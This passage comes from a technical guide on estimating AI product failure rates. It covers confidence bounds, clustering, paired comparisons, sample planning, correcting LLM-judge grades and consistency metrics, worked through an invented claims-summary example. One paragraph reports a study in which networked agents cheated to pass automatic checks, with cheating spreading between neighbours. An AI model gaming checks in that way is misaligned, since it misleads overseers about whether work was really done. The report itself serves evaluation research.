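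This bound puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% risk on that side, so the same derivation gives about 3.7/n. A vendor should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. A 99% one-sided bound is about 4.6/n.

Drug safety researchers use the rule when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age. In the claims example, suppose 30 of the 400 summaries concerned hail damage and none failed. The upper bound on the failure rate for hail claims would be about 10%, so the absence of failures would not show that the product handles hail claims better than others.

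*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked whenever a study reports no harmful events. If one expert skims 400 summaries, another checks every figure in 400 summaries against the file, and neither finds an error, the formula gives 0.75% for both because the sample size is the same.

Showing that a failure rate is very low requires a large test. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, the threshold that Pieces Technologies advertised, a vendor needs about 300,000 independent outputs with no failures. At five minutes per summary, checking them would take 25,000 hours. If the experts found one failure, the vendor would need about 474,000 outputs in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

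A good product can also fail this kind of test. If its true failure rate is half the claimed limit, a sample just large enough to prove the claim will contain at least one failure 78% of the time. A vendor that wants a good chance of passing must either get the failure rate well below the claimed limit or run a larger test that allows a few failures.

### Several summaries from the same insurer

All of these formulas assume that the outputs are independent. The claims vendor drew ten summaries from each of 40 insurers, and an insurer with confusing forms may account for several failures. Ten summaries from that insurer provide less information about the product than ten from different insurers.

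The within-insurer correlation, written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is 0 if two summaries from the same insurer are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all ten summaries from an insurer always pass or fail together. For example, ρ would be about 0.2 if the 20 failures came from nine insurers, with 5, 4, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 failures respectively. If failures occurred independently at the same rate, they would typically affect about 16 insurers.

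The design effect is the variance of the estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would have. *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives the usual formula, in which m is the number of items in each group:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten summaries per insurer and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8. Dividing 400 by 2.8 gives an effective sample size of about 143, so the 400 summaries are about as informative as 143 independent ones. Using 143 as n in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 3.3%–7.6% to about 2.5%–9.9%. If the design effect is the same for severe failures, their interval widens to about 0.1%–3.5%, but two severe failures are too few to check that assumption.

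| Within-insurer correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 211 | 2.8% to 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 143 | 2.5% to 9.9% |
| 0.4 | 4.6 | 87 | 2.0% to 11.8% |
| 1 | 10.0 | 40 | 1.4% to 16.5% |

The wider interval suits a buyer outside the group, who wants to know how the product performs for insurers in general. If the 40 insurers were the vendor's only customers and the published rate covered only them, the design effect above would be the wrong correction, because the sample would already include every insurer and differences between them would add no sampling error.

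Miller calculates a clustered standard error directly from the results. In the claims example, the average insurer has 0.5 failures. The vendor subtracts 0.5 from each insurer's count, squares the 40 differences, adds them, takes the square root and divides by 400. With the failures distributed as above, the result is 1.8 points, compared with a simple standard error of 1.1. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found the clustered standard error was three times the simple one. For RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

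Miller then adds and subtracts 1.96 clustered standard errors, which gives 1.5% to 8.5% for the claims product. This interval is symmetrical, so it has the same weakness as the simple one when failures are rare. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, such clustered intervals also contained the true value less often than they should in small samples. The Wilson interval with an effective sample size is a better choice for 20 failures. Miller's version is adequate when there are hundreds of groups and many failures.

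A sample with only a few groups can't show how much groups differ. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on maths problems generated from templates, where the names and numbers change but the underlying question doesn't. When 100 problems came from only ten templates, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score 51% of the time. A bootstrap that resampled whole templates raised this to 85%. On a programming test where all 40 tasks came from one software project, the interval from a bootstrap that resampled projects never contained the true score, because there was only one project to resample.

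Qiu raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few sources by estimating the correlation from other data, such as earlier tests, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. The method worked when each problem counted as a pass or fail on one attempt, but not when a model passed a problem if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

The claims vendor has 40 insurers, more than in Qiu's hardest cases, but its correlation estimate of 0.2 still rests on only 20 failures. It should compare that estimate with earlier tests if it has any. Otherwise, it could also publish the intervals for correlations of 0.1 and 0.4.

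### Comparing two versions on the same files

Suppose the vendor tests an updated version of the product and finds 12 failures in 400 instead of 20. If we again treat the files as independent for simplicity, and each version has its own sample of 400, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 1.4 points. The improvement is 2 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.7, so the vendor can't rule out that the update increased the failure rate.

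Running both versions on the same 400 files gives a more precise answer, because a badly scanned file is difficult for both.

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 379 files | 1 file |
| Old version fails | 9 files | 11 files |

The two versions have the same result on 390 files, so only the other ten provide evidence about which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those ten would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would then be 22/1,024, or 2.1%. McNemar's test calculates this probability. Arawjo recommends the slightly less cautious mid-p form of the test, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed and gives 1.2% here. Either way, the update probably helped.

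The vendor also needs an interval for the size of the improvement, and for small pass/fail tests Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price. Let b be the number of files that only the old version fails, and c the number that only the new version fails. The method adds one to each count and two to the number of files, so u = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and v = (c + 1)/(n + 2). The interval is:

u − v ± z √( (u + v − (u − v)²) / (n + 2) )

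With b = 9, c = 1 and n = 400, the improvement is between 0.3 and 3.7 points. Miller's paired formula, which uses the ordinary standard error of the file-by-file differences, gives 0.5 to 3.5 points, so both intervals exclude zero.

A paired comparison can still be inconclusive. If the new version had fixed eight files and spoiled four, leaving 16 failures, the Bonett–Price interval would run from −0.8 to 2.8 points, which includes zero. If all nine fixed files in the table came from one insurer, the vendor would have learned mostly about that insurer, so grouped files need a clustered version of the paired calculation.

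For a paired product test of up to a few hundred files, the Bonett–Price interval is a better default than the Bayesian model that Bowyer and colleagues prefer. In Arawjo's simulations, Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage and ran much faster, while the Bayesian method deteriorated above about 125 items. However, the main simulations stopped at 100 items. With thousands of files and many disagreements between versions, Miller's simpler formula is fine.

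Checking whether two versions' separate intervals overlap is the wrong way to compare them. The new version's 12 failures give an interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, which overlaps the old version's 3.3% to 7.6%, yet the paired test finds a difference. Even with separate samples, two 95% intervals that barely touch are fairly strong evidence of a difference.

### Planning the sample size

A vendor should decide how precise the result needs to be before paying experts. To measure a rate near p to within d on either side, rearrange the simple interval:

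n = z² p(1 − p) / d²

For an expected rate of 5% and a margin of 1 percentage point, this gives about 1,825 summaries. Because d is squared, halving the margin requires four times as many. According to *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, Swedish researchers planned a hospital study in much the same way. They expected preventable harm in about 5% of admissions and chose 2,000 records to measure it to within 1 percentage point.

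Showing that a product meets a limit takes a larger sample than the error margin alone would require. Suppose a rule allows at most 6% of summaries to fail and the product's true failure rate is 5%. With about 2,170 summaries, a measured rate of exactly 5% would put the upper end of the Wilson interval at 6%. But the measured rate will be above 5% about half the time, and the test would then fail to show that the product meets the limit. The vendor needs about 4,200 summaries for an 80% chance of showing that it does.

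That 80% is the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting an effect that is really there. For a comparison of two versions, Miller's formula with one run per question becomes:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Here δ (delta) is the smallest difference worth detecting and V is the variance of the file-by-file differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For pass/fail results, V is the share of files on which the versions disagree, minus δ². In Miller's example, where scores are continuous and V is 1/9, detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 969 questions.

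| Goal | Independent summaries needed |
|---|---|
| Measure a rate near 5% to within 2 points | 460 |
| Measure a rate near 5% to within 1 point | 1,825 |
| Show that a true rate of 5% is below 6% (80% power) | 4,200 |
| Detect a fall from 5% to 4% with separate samples (80% power) | 6,740 for each version |
| Detect the same fall on the same files, if the versions disagree on 3% of them (80% power) | 2,350, each run through both versions |
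| Support a severe failure rate below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000, with no severe failures |

If the summaries come in groups, the vendor multiplies these numbers by the design effect. With ten summaries per insurer and a correlation of 0.2, measuring a 5% rate to within 1 point would take about 5,100 summaries from 510 insurers.

Drawing more summaries from the same insurers helps much less than adding insurers. If the vendor doubled its sample to 20 summaries from each of the 40 insurers, the design effect would rise to 4.8 and the effective sample would grow only from 143 to 167. Checking five summaries from each of 80 insurers would give an effective sample of 222 while keeping the total at 400 summaries. With 40 insurers and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample can never exceed 200, however many summaries the experts read. Qiu found a similar limit with the maths templates, where doubling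 the problems per template from five to ten reduced the variation in scores by only about 2%.

### What the interval does not cover

An interval does not correct for a wrong definition of failure. If the vendor's checklist had left out exclusions, the experts would have counted fewer failures, and the formula would have given a narrower interval around a rate that was too low.

An unrepresentative sample causes the same kind of error. The failure rate for storm claims is 11%, above even the widened interval's upper limit of 9.9%, so that interval would mislead an insurer that handles only storm claims. The design effect accounts for ordinary differences between insurers like the 40 in the sample, but not for a customer that does a different kind of work.

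The interval also applies only to the version the experts tested. If the product changes, its true failure rate may move outside the interval, and no calculation on the old 400 summaries can detect that.

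## Correcting for mistakes in grading

The intervals calculated so far don't account for mistakes the experts may have made in grading the 400 claim summaries. Graders sometimes fail good outputs and pass bad ones.

### Mistakes by experts and in answer keys

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, with answers supplied by the specialists who wrote them. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in OpenAI's Codex harness, got 49 right. It first appeared to have failed several more, but when the researchers took those cases back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected solution every time. Astra's final failure rate was 2%, and each of these errors would have added another two percentage points if left uncorrected.

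To keep grading simple, the researchers asked for numerical answers that a program could check. They avoided an LLM judge because it would introduce errors of its own. Two problems still turned out to be ambiguous about which conventions to use.

A grader who rechecks only the apparent failures can only lower the failure rate. That hardly matters in *TheoPhysEval*, because a wrong answer is very unlikely to match a wrong solution to several digits. It matters more for claim summaries, which are graded only as pass or fail, so if an expert overlooks a missing exclusion, nothing in the grade shows the mistake.

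*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in six published physics benchmarks. On three of them, physicists reviewed 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to model errors. The rest came from flawed questions, wrong answer keys or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key listed √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

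On a fourth benchmark, the model's score rose from 47% to 79% after the review. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the physicists looked for flaws only in questions the model had failed and then dropped the flawed ones. The rise from 61% to 87% on a condensed-matter benchmark is better evidence, because the physicists kept 49 of the 50 questions, repairing 29, and used the same LLM judge before and after.

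Experts can also disagree when both grade carefully. The claims vendor's definition of failure covers leaving out an exclusion that "might apply", and two experienced handlers could read that differently. If two experts grade every summary, the vendor can report how many summaries both experts marked as failures and how many only one did. Frequent disagreement suggests that the definition needs to be clearer.

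### Sensitivity and specificity

Experts would need more than 800 hours to check 10,000 summaries at five minutes each. An LLM judge can do it far more cheaply, but its mistakes follow patterns. Arawjo lists known biases towards longer answers, confident answers, answers in a particular position and the judge's own writing.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a judge detects failures. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of good outputs that it passes.

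In the invented claims example, the vendor runs a judge on the 400 summaries that experts have already graded. The judge flags 16 of the 20 failures (a sensitivity of 0.80) and passes 361 of the 380 good summaries (a specificity of 0.95). The vendor then runs it on 10,000 more summaries, drawn in the same way, and it flags 800, or 8%.

To get from the flagged rate to the true failure rate, write r for the true rate. The judge flags a share r × sensitivity of all summaries correctly and a share (1 − r) × (1 − specificity) by mistake, so:

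flagged rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain r gives:

flagged rate = r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the claims product, this is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.03/0.75, which is 4%. The table applies that rate to the 10,000 summaries.

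| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Good summaries | 480 | 9,120 | 9,600 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Most of the flags are false alarms because good summaries far outnumber bad ones, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 5% of summaries even if the product were perfect.

The judge would also make products look more alike than they are. It would flag 5.75% of summaries from a product that fails 1% of the time and 12.5% from one that fails 10% of the time, so a tenfold difference would look about twofold. Above a true failure rate of 20%, the judge would flag too few summaries instead of too many.

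### The interval around the corrected rate

Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect screening tests since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges and add an interval that allows for uncertainty about the judge. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately:

[ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] ÷ (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

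- f is the flagged rate and n is the number of summaries that only the judge graded.
- r is the corrected failure rate.
- q₀ is the specificity, measured on m₀ good summaries.
- q₁ is the sensitivity, measured on m₁ failures.

If the vendor knew the sensitivity and specificity exactly, only the first term would remain, and the interval would run from 3.3% to 4.7%. With all three terms and Lee and colleagues' adjustments for small samples, it runs from 0.8% to 7.2%.

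The specificity term accounts for about 85% of the variance. A small error in specificity affects all 9,600 good summaries, while an error in sensitivity affects only the 400 failures. The corrected rate would be 2.7% with a specificity of 0.94 and 5.3% with a specificity of 0.96.

This interval is wider than the 3.3% to 7.6% that the vendor had from the 400 expert grades alone, so adding ten thousand judge scores made the estimate less precise. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same expert labels to measure the failure rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, their formula requires both to be above about 85% when half of all outputs fail. When 5% fail, both must be about 96%, even with unlimited judge scores.

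None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough to meet the condition. A judge did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the experts' grades only to learn about the judge. Those 400 grades are also direct evidence of the failure rate, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses them for both purposes. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the idea as accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias statistically. In the claims example, it works like this:

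1. Experts grade a random sample of 400 summaries and fail 20, or 5%.
2. The judge grades the same 400 and flags 35 (16 failures and 19 good summaries), or 8.75%. It therefore overstates the failure rate by 3.75 percentage points.
3. The judge grades the other 10,000 and flags 8%.
4. The vendor subtracts the judge's bias from this figure, which gives 8% − 3.75%, or 4.25%.
5. The variance has two parts, which the vendor adds together. One is f(1 − f)/n for the 10,000 judge scores. The other is the variance of the differences between judge and experts, divided by 400.

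The resulting interval runs from 1.9% to 6.6%, which is still slightly wider than the one from the expert grades alone. A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the judge less weight:

corrected rate = expert rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 400)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best λ for pass/fail grades. Among the 400 summaries, experts failed 46% of those the judge flagged and 1% of those it passed. Multiplying the difference, about 0.45, by 10,000/10,400 gives a λ of 0.43. The corrected rate is 5% + 0.43 × (8% − 8.75%), or 4.7%.

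| Method | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge flags | 8% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 4% | 0.8% to 7.2% |
| Ordinary PPI | 4.25% | 1.9% to 6.6% |
| PPI++ | 4.7% | 3.2% to 6.8% |
| 400 expert grades alone | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

Of the five, the raw judge score has the narrowest interval and is the only one that is clearly wrong. All five intervals assume that the summaries are independent.

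### When a judge saves expert labels

The saving depends on ρ² (rho squared), the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. It is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. Arawjo gives this formula for the number of expert labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

effective labels = expert labels / ( 1 − ρ² × (1 − expert labels / all summaries) )

For the claims judge, ρ² is about 0.33, so 400 expert labels combined with the judge's grades give about as much precision as 590 expert labels alone. The judge saves roughly 190 expert checks, or 16 hours of work at five minutes each. If the vendor needed 200 other expert-graded summaries to develop the judge's prompt, the judge would have saved no work on this first test. It might still do so overall if the vendor reuses it on later tests.

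Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and abandoning a judge below 0.2. In simulations, expert labels combined with scores from a judge at 0.4 were as useful as about 1.5 times as many labels alone. The benefit also depends on the number of outputs. At 0.4, adding 300 judge scores to 30 expert labels helps only about as much as adding 17 more labels.

Chen and colleagues used human votes on about 10% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, 41 to 49 per pair of models, to correct two weak LLM judges. PPI++ gave 90% intervals 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen. But the human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so these judges did not reduce the number of human votes needed. Uncorrected judge scores were worse still, and for some model pairs their intervals never contained the true rate.

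Grading mistakes are especially hard to correct for when failures are rare. The experts found only two severe failures in the 400 summaries, too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity. More judge scores won't help until experts have found more severe failures.

### Using the judge on new material

PPI requires the expert-graded summaries to come from the same population as the rest. If a storm season raised the true failure rate to 10% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the judge would flag 12.5% of summaries. Rogan–Gladen would correctly return 10%, but PPI++ with the old expert grades would return only 6.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason, despite its wider intervals.

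The assumption that the judge behaves the same way on new material is often doubtful, though. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used two judges to compare two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw judge scores put it 12 to 13 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same judge error rates put Gemma 3 even further behind, by 22 to 33 points, with intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at grading Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's.

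PPI++ with separate human labels for each model correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but its estimate of the lead, about 14 points, was far too large. No correction can fully fix the comparison when the judge is barely better than guessing.

If the claims vendor updates its product and the new version writes longer summaries, the judge may miss more or fewer failures than before. The vendor should therefore have experts grade a fresh sample from the new version before relying on the judge again.

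### Why high agreement isn't enough

A judge that mostly agrees with people can still get the failure rate wrong, yet many researchers check for agreement and then analyse the judge's raw scores. The claims judge agrees with the experts on 377 of 400 summaries, or 94%, but its raw failure rate is nearly double the corrected one. The experts passed 95% of the summaries, so a judge that passed everything would agree with them more often than the claims judge does.

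Cohen's kappa is a stricter measure because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Researchers conventionally call 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". The claims judge scores 0.55, which is below both ranges.

Comparing raw judge scores can show differences that don't exist, even when kappa is high. While developing the evalstats program, Arawjo simulated studies in which two or more groups had the same true average, and counted how often a test on raw judge scores reported a difference. For ratings on a five-point scale, these false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. The false positive rate returned to the intended 5% only when agreement was above 0.99.

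This is probably because agreement measures mostly reflect random noise. A noisy judge hides every difference, including false ones. As the noise falls, agreement rises, and any remaining bias in favour of one group shows up more clearly. For pass/fail grades, a higher kappa does bring fewer false positives, but in one simulated case the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

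Arawjo also uses real essays to demonstrate the problem. Six LLM judges from different providers scored 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Arawjo imagines a careful researcher who averages the six scores and compares them with trained raters' scores for 30 random essays per topic. The kappa between them is 0.66, or "substantial agreement". The researcher then runs a standard test on the raw judge scores and finds a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002).

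The trained raters had in fact scored all 860 essays, and their scores show no significant difference (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated essays on one topic and slightly underrated those on another. With a PPI correction, the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays the raters scored, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. A small human sample is often good enough on its own, and here using only the 30 human scores per topic, without a judge, gave the same rate of false findings.

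### A procedure for using a judge

The vendor should first develop the judge on summaries that it won't use for the correction, just as it shouldn't tune the product on its test files. It should then choose summaries for expert grading at random, not just from those the judge flagged. Experts who saw only flagged summaries would never find the failures that the judge misses.

Arawjo suggests at least 30 human labels for each version or group, with 15 as an absolute minimum. That is too few when failures are rare, because a sample of 30 may contain none. It makes more sense to set the sample size by the number of failures it should contain. Twenty failures is a reasonable minimum, which means labeling about 400 summaries at a 5% failure rate. Even then, the 95% interval for the judge's sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%.

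The graders should be people who could do the job themselves, such as experienced claims handlers. Two should grade each summary independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which version produced the summary, and a third should settle disagreements. They should then recheck the summaries where they and the judge disagree, along with a random sample of those that both passed. If four of the judge's 19 apparent false alarms turned out to be real failures, the experts' count of failures would rise from 20 to 24, and the Rogan–Gladen rate from 4% to 5.1%.

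Combining Fiedler's and Arawjo's checklists, a vendor that publishes a rate based on a judge should report:

- whether the rate is raw or corrected, and by which method
- the judge's model, version, prompt and settings
- how many summaries the experts graded, how the vendor chose them and which product version they came from
- who the experts were, how often they agreed with each other and how they settled disputes
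- the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals (for the claims judge, 58% to 92% and 92% to 97%)
- ρ² and the effective number of labels (0.33 and 590)
- the corrected rate with an interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge

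## Measuring consistency across runs, conditions and versions

Even when every output is graded correctly, a failure rate is an average, usually from a single run of each task. It doesn't show whether the same tasks would fail again, or whether the rate will still be accurate after the product's next update.

### What an average hides

Two different products could both have the 5% failure rate in the invented claims example. In the first, every file has a 5% chance of failing each time the product summarises it, regardless of earlier runs. In the second, the same 5% of files fail on every run and the rest never fail. Experts who grade one summary of each of the 400 files will find about 20 failures in either case.

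The difference appears when the vendor runs every file eight times. The first product has a 0.95^8, or 66%, chance of producing eight good summaries of a file, so about 135 of the 400 files get at least one bad summary. The second produces eight good summaries for 380 files and eight bad ones for the other 20. Researchers call the share of tasks that succeed on all of k runs pass^k, and the share that succeed on at least one of them pass@k.

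| | Every file fails 5% of the time | 5% of files always fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on one run | 5% | 5% |
| All eight runs succeed (pass^8) | 66% | 95% |
| At least one of eight runs succeeds (pass@8) | Almost 100% | 95% |

The 66% figure is valid only if runs of the same file are independent. If a faulty search index gave the product last year's policy all afternoon, eight runs that afternoon could all fail.

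A buyer would handle the two products differently. If failures are random, running each file twice and comparing the summaries will expose many of them. If the same files always fail, a second run repeats the mistake, but the vendor can find out what those files have in common and send similar ones to a person.

The vendor can tell which kind of product it has by rerunning only the 20 files that failed, rather than running every file eight times. About one would fail again with the first product, and all 20 would with the second. Most real products probably fall in between.

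### Tasks with many steps

Small failure rates add up when a task has several steps. If each of ten steps succeeds 99% of the time, all ten succeed about 90% of the time (0.99^10). With 100 steps, the figure is 37%. For a ten-step task to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.5% of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, that one failed step spoils the result and that no later step repairs it. If one bad scan tends to make several steps fail together, the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, and more than 90% of tasks succeed. An agent that notices a failed search and tries again will also succeed more often. But testing each step separately on clean inputs does not test the whole chain, so a developer should also measure the failure rate of the finished task.

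When agents share work, they can badly violate the assumption that their results are independent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on tasks where an agent could cheat to pass an automatic check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A cheating rate measured on agents working alone would therefore be a poor guide to the rate in a team.

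### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a wider set of measurements for agents. They surveyed how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, and derived twelve metrics across four dimensions. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measure them |
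|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, types of action, order of actions, resources used | Run each task five times and compare the results, the steps taken and the cost |
| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompt | Divide accuracy with broken tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Compare the agent's stated confidence with its actual results |
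| Safety | Compliance, harm severity | Have an LLM judge look for broken rules and grade the harm |

Discrimination is the chance that a successful task has a higher stated confidence than a failed one. The Brier metric is 1 minus the average squared gap between stated confidence and outcome, so it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

The formula for outcome consistency uses p, the share of a task's runs that succeed:

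outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

The consistency score comes from the variance of a pass/fail result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a task succeeds. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when the task succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

For the first claims product, p is 0.95 for every file, so its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.95 − 1)², or 0.81. For the second, p is either 0 or 1 for each file, and both values give 1, so the average is 1. An airline agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts scores only 0.04 on that task.

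A product that always fails also scores 1, so the metric is useful only next to a failure rate. Running each task only five times makes a product look more consistent than it is. A task that succeeds exactly half the time has a true score of 0, but its score from five runs averages 0.2. Anyone quoting results should use the final paper, because readers found a mistake in an earlier version's consistency calculation.

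The claims vendor can avoid the problem of small numbers of runs by using its second run of the failed files. The average of p(1 − p) is the chance that a file fails once and then succeeds, so:

outcome consistency = 1 − 4 × failure rate × share of failed files that succeed on the second run

Suppose 12 of the 20 failed files fail again and eight succeed. Outcome consistency is then 1 − 4 × 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.92. With only 20 files, the true share that fail again could be from 39% to 78%, which puts the score between about 0.88 and 0.96 even if the 5% is exactly right.

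### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers kept only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors.

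Researchers in one study ran each task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. They also reworded each task in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose much less than accuracy. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The separate dimensions moved differently:

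- Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order.
- Most models coped well with broken tools and changed formats. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, even though the meaning stayed the same.
- Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.
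- Recent models broke fewer safety rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tests.

Part of the slow progress may come from how the score works, since most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics. The low outcome consistency is stronger evidence of slow progress, because that metric had plenty of room to rise.

The τ-bench results also rest on few tasks, each of which counts for almost four percentage points of accuracy. The error bars in the charts cover only one standard error on each side. The study used a single harness for each benchmark, and its newest models came out several months before the current ones. It shows that accuracy and reliability can improve at different speeds, but because of these limits it can't show how consistent a product released in December 2026 is.

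### Combining the metrics into one score

Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability with equal weight. An agent that scores 0.60, 0.95 and 0.85 gets 0.80, and so does one that scores 0.90, 0.65 and 0.85. An insurer that sends every request in the same format would prefer the second agent, while a chatbot company whose users phrase things in many ways might prefer the first. The researchers acknowledge that other weights may suit other uses and advise readers to look at the individual metrics.

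They leave safety out of the average so that the average doesn't hide rare disasters, but their safety score can hide them too. To compute it, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that causes the most serious grade of harm (1.0) in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that causes the mildest grade (0.25) in 4% of tasks. Reporting a separate rate for each severity class would distinguish the two agents.

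Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy. A model that was always right would also be consistent, but they say that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks, and that two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

They're right about the models they tested, but the objection partly holds for outcome consistency in accurate products. If a product succeeds on 95% of runs, its outcome consistency can't fall below 0.81, however randomly it fails. At 99%, the minimum is 0.96. Two good products will therefore have similar scores even if one fails at random and the other always fails on the same files. The share of failed files that fail again doesn't have this problem, so it suits a product like the claims summariser better.

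Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that suggests the same ideas every time isn't much use. The claims product should always give the same payout limit, but it doesn't need to use the same sentences.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Newer models still give inconsistent answers on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

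The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated runs and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across the 18 models, the gap between being right at least once and being right every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The failure rate per question family is easy to confuse with the failure rate per try. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the top scorer was GPT-6.2 Astra and that "even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time". The 8% is the share of question families on which the model failed at least once. On a single try, the best models fail on 2% to 4% of questions.

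These figures come from a hard test set, so none of them is a failure rate for ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so a product that handles only typed text might do considerably better.

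Comparing one try with many is still informative because both use the same questions. Kelly and colleagues also publish 95% intervals for the gap. With only 136 families, the interval around a score of 92.4% runs from about 87% to 96% if the families are independent, so small differences between the leading models may be due to chance.

### Published rates of cheating

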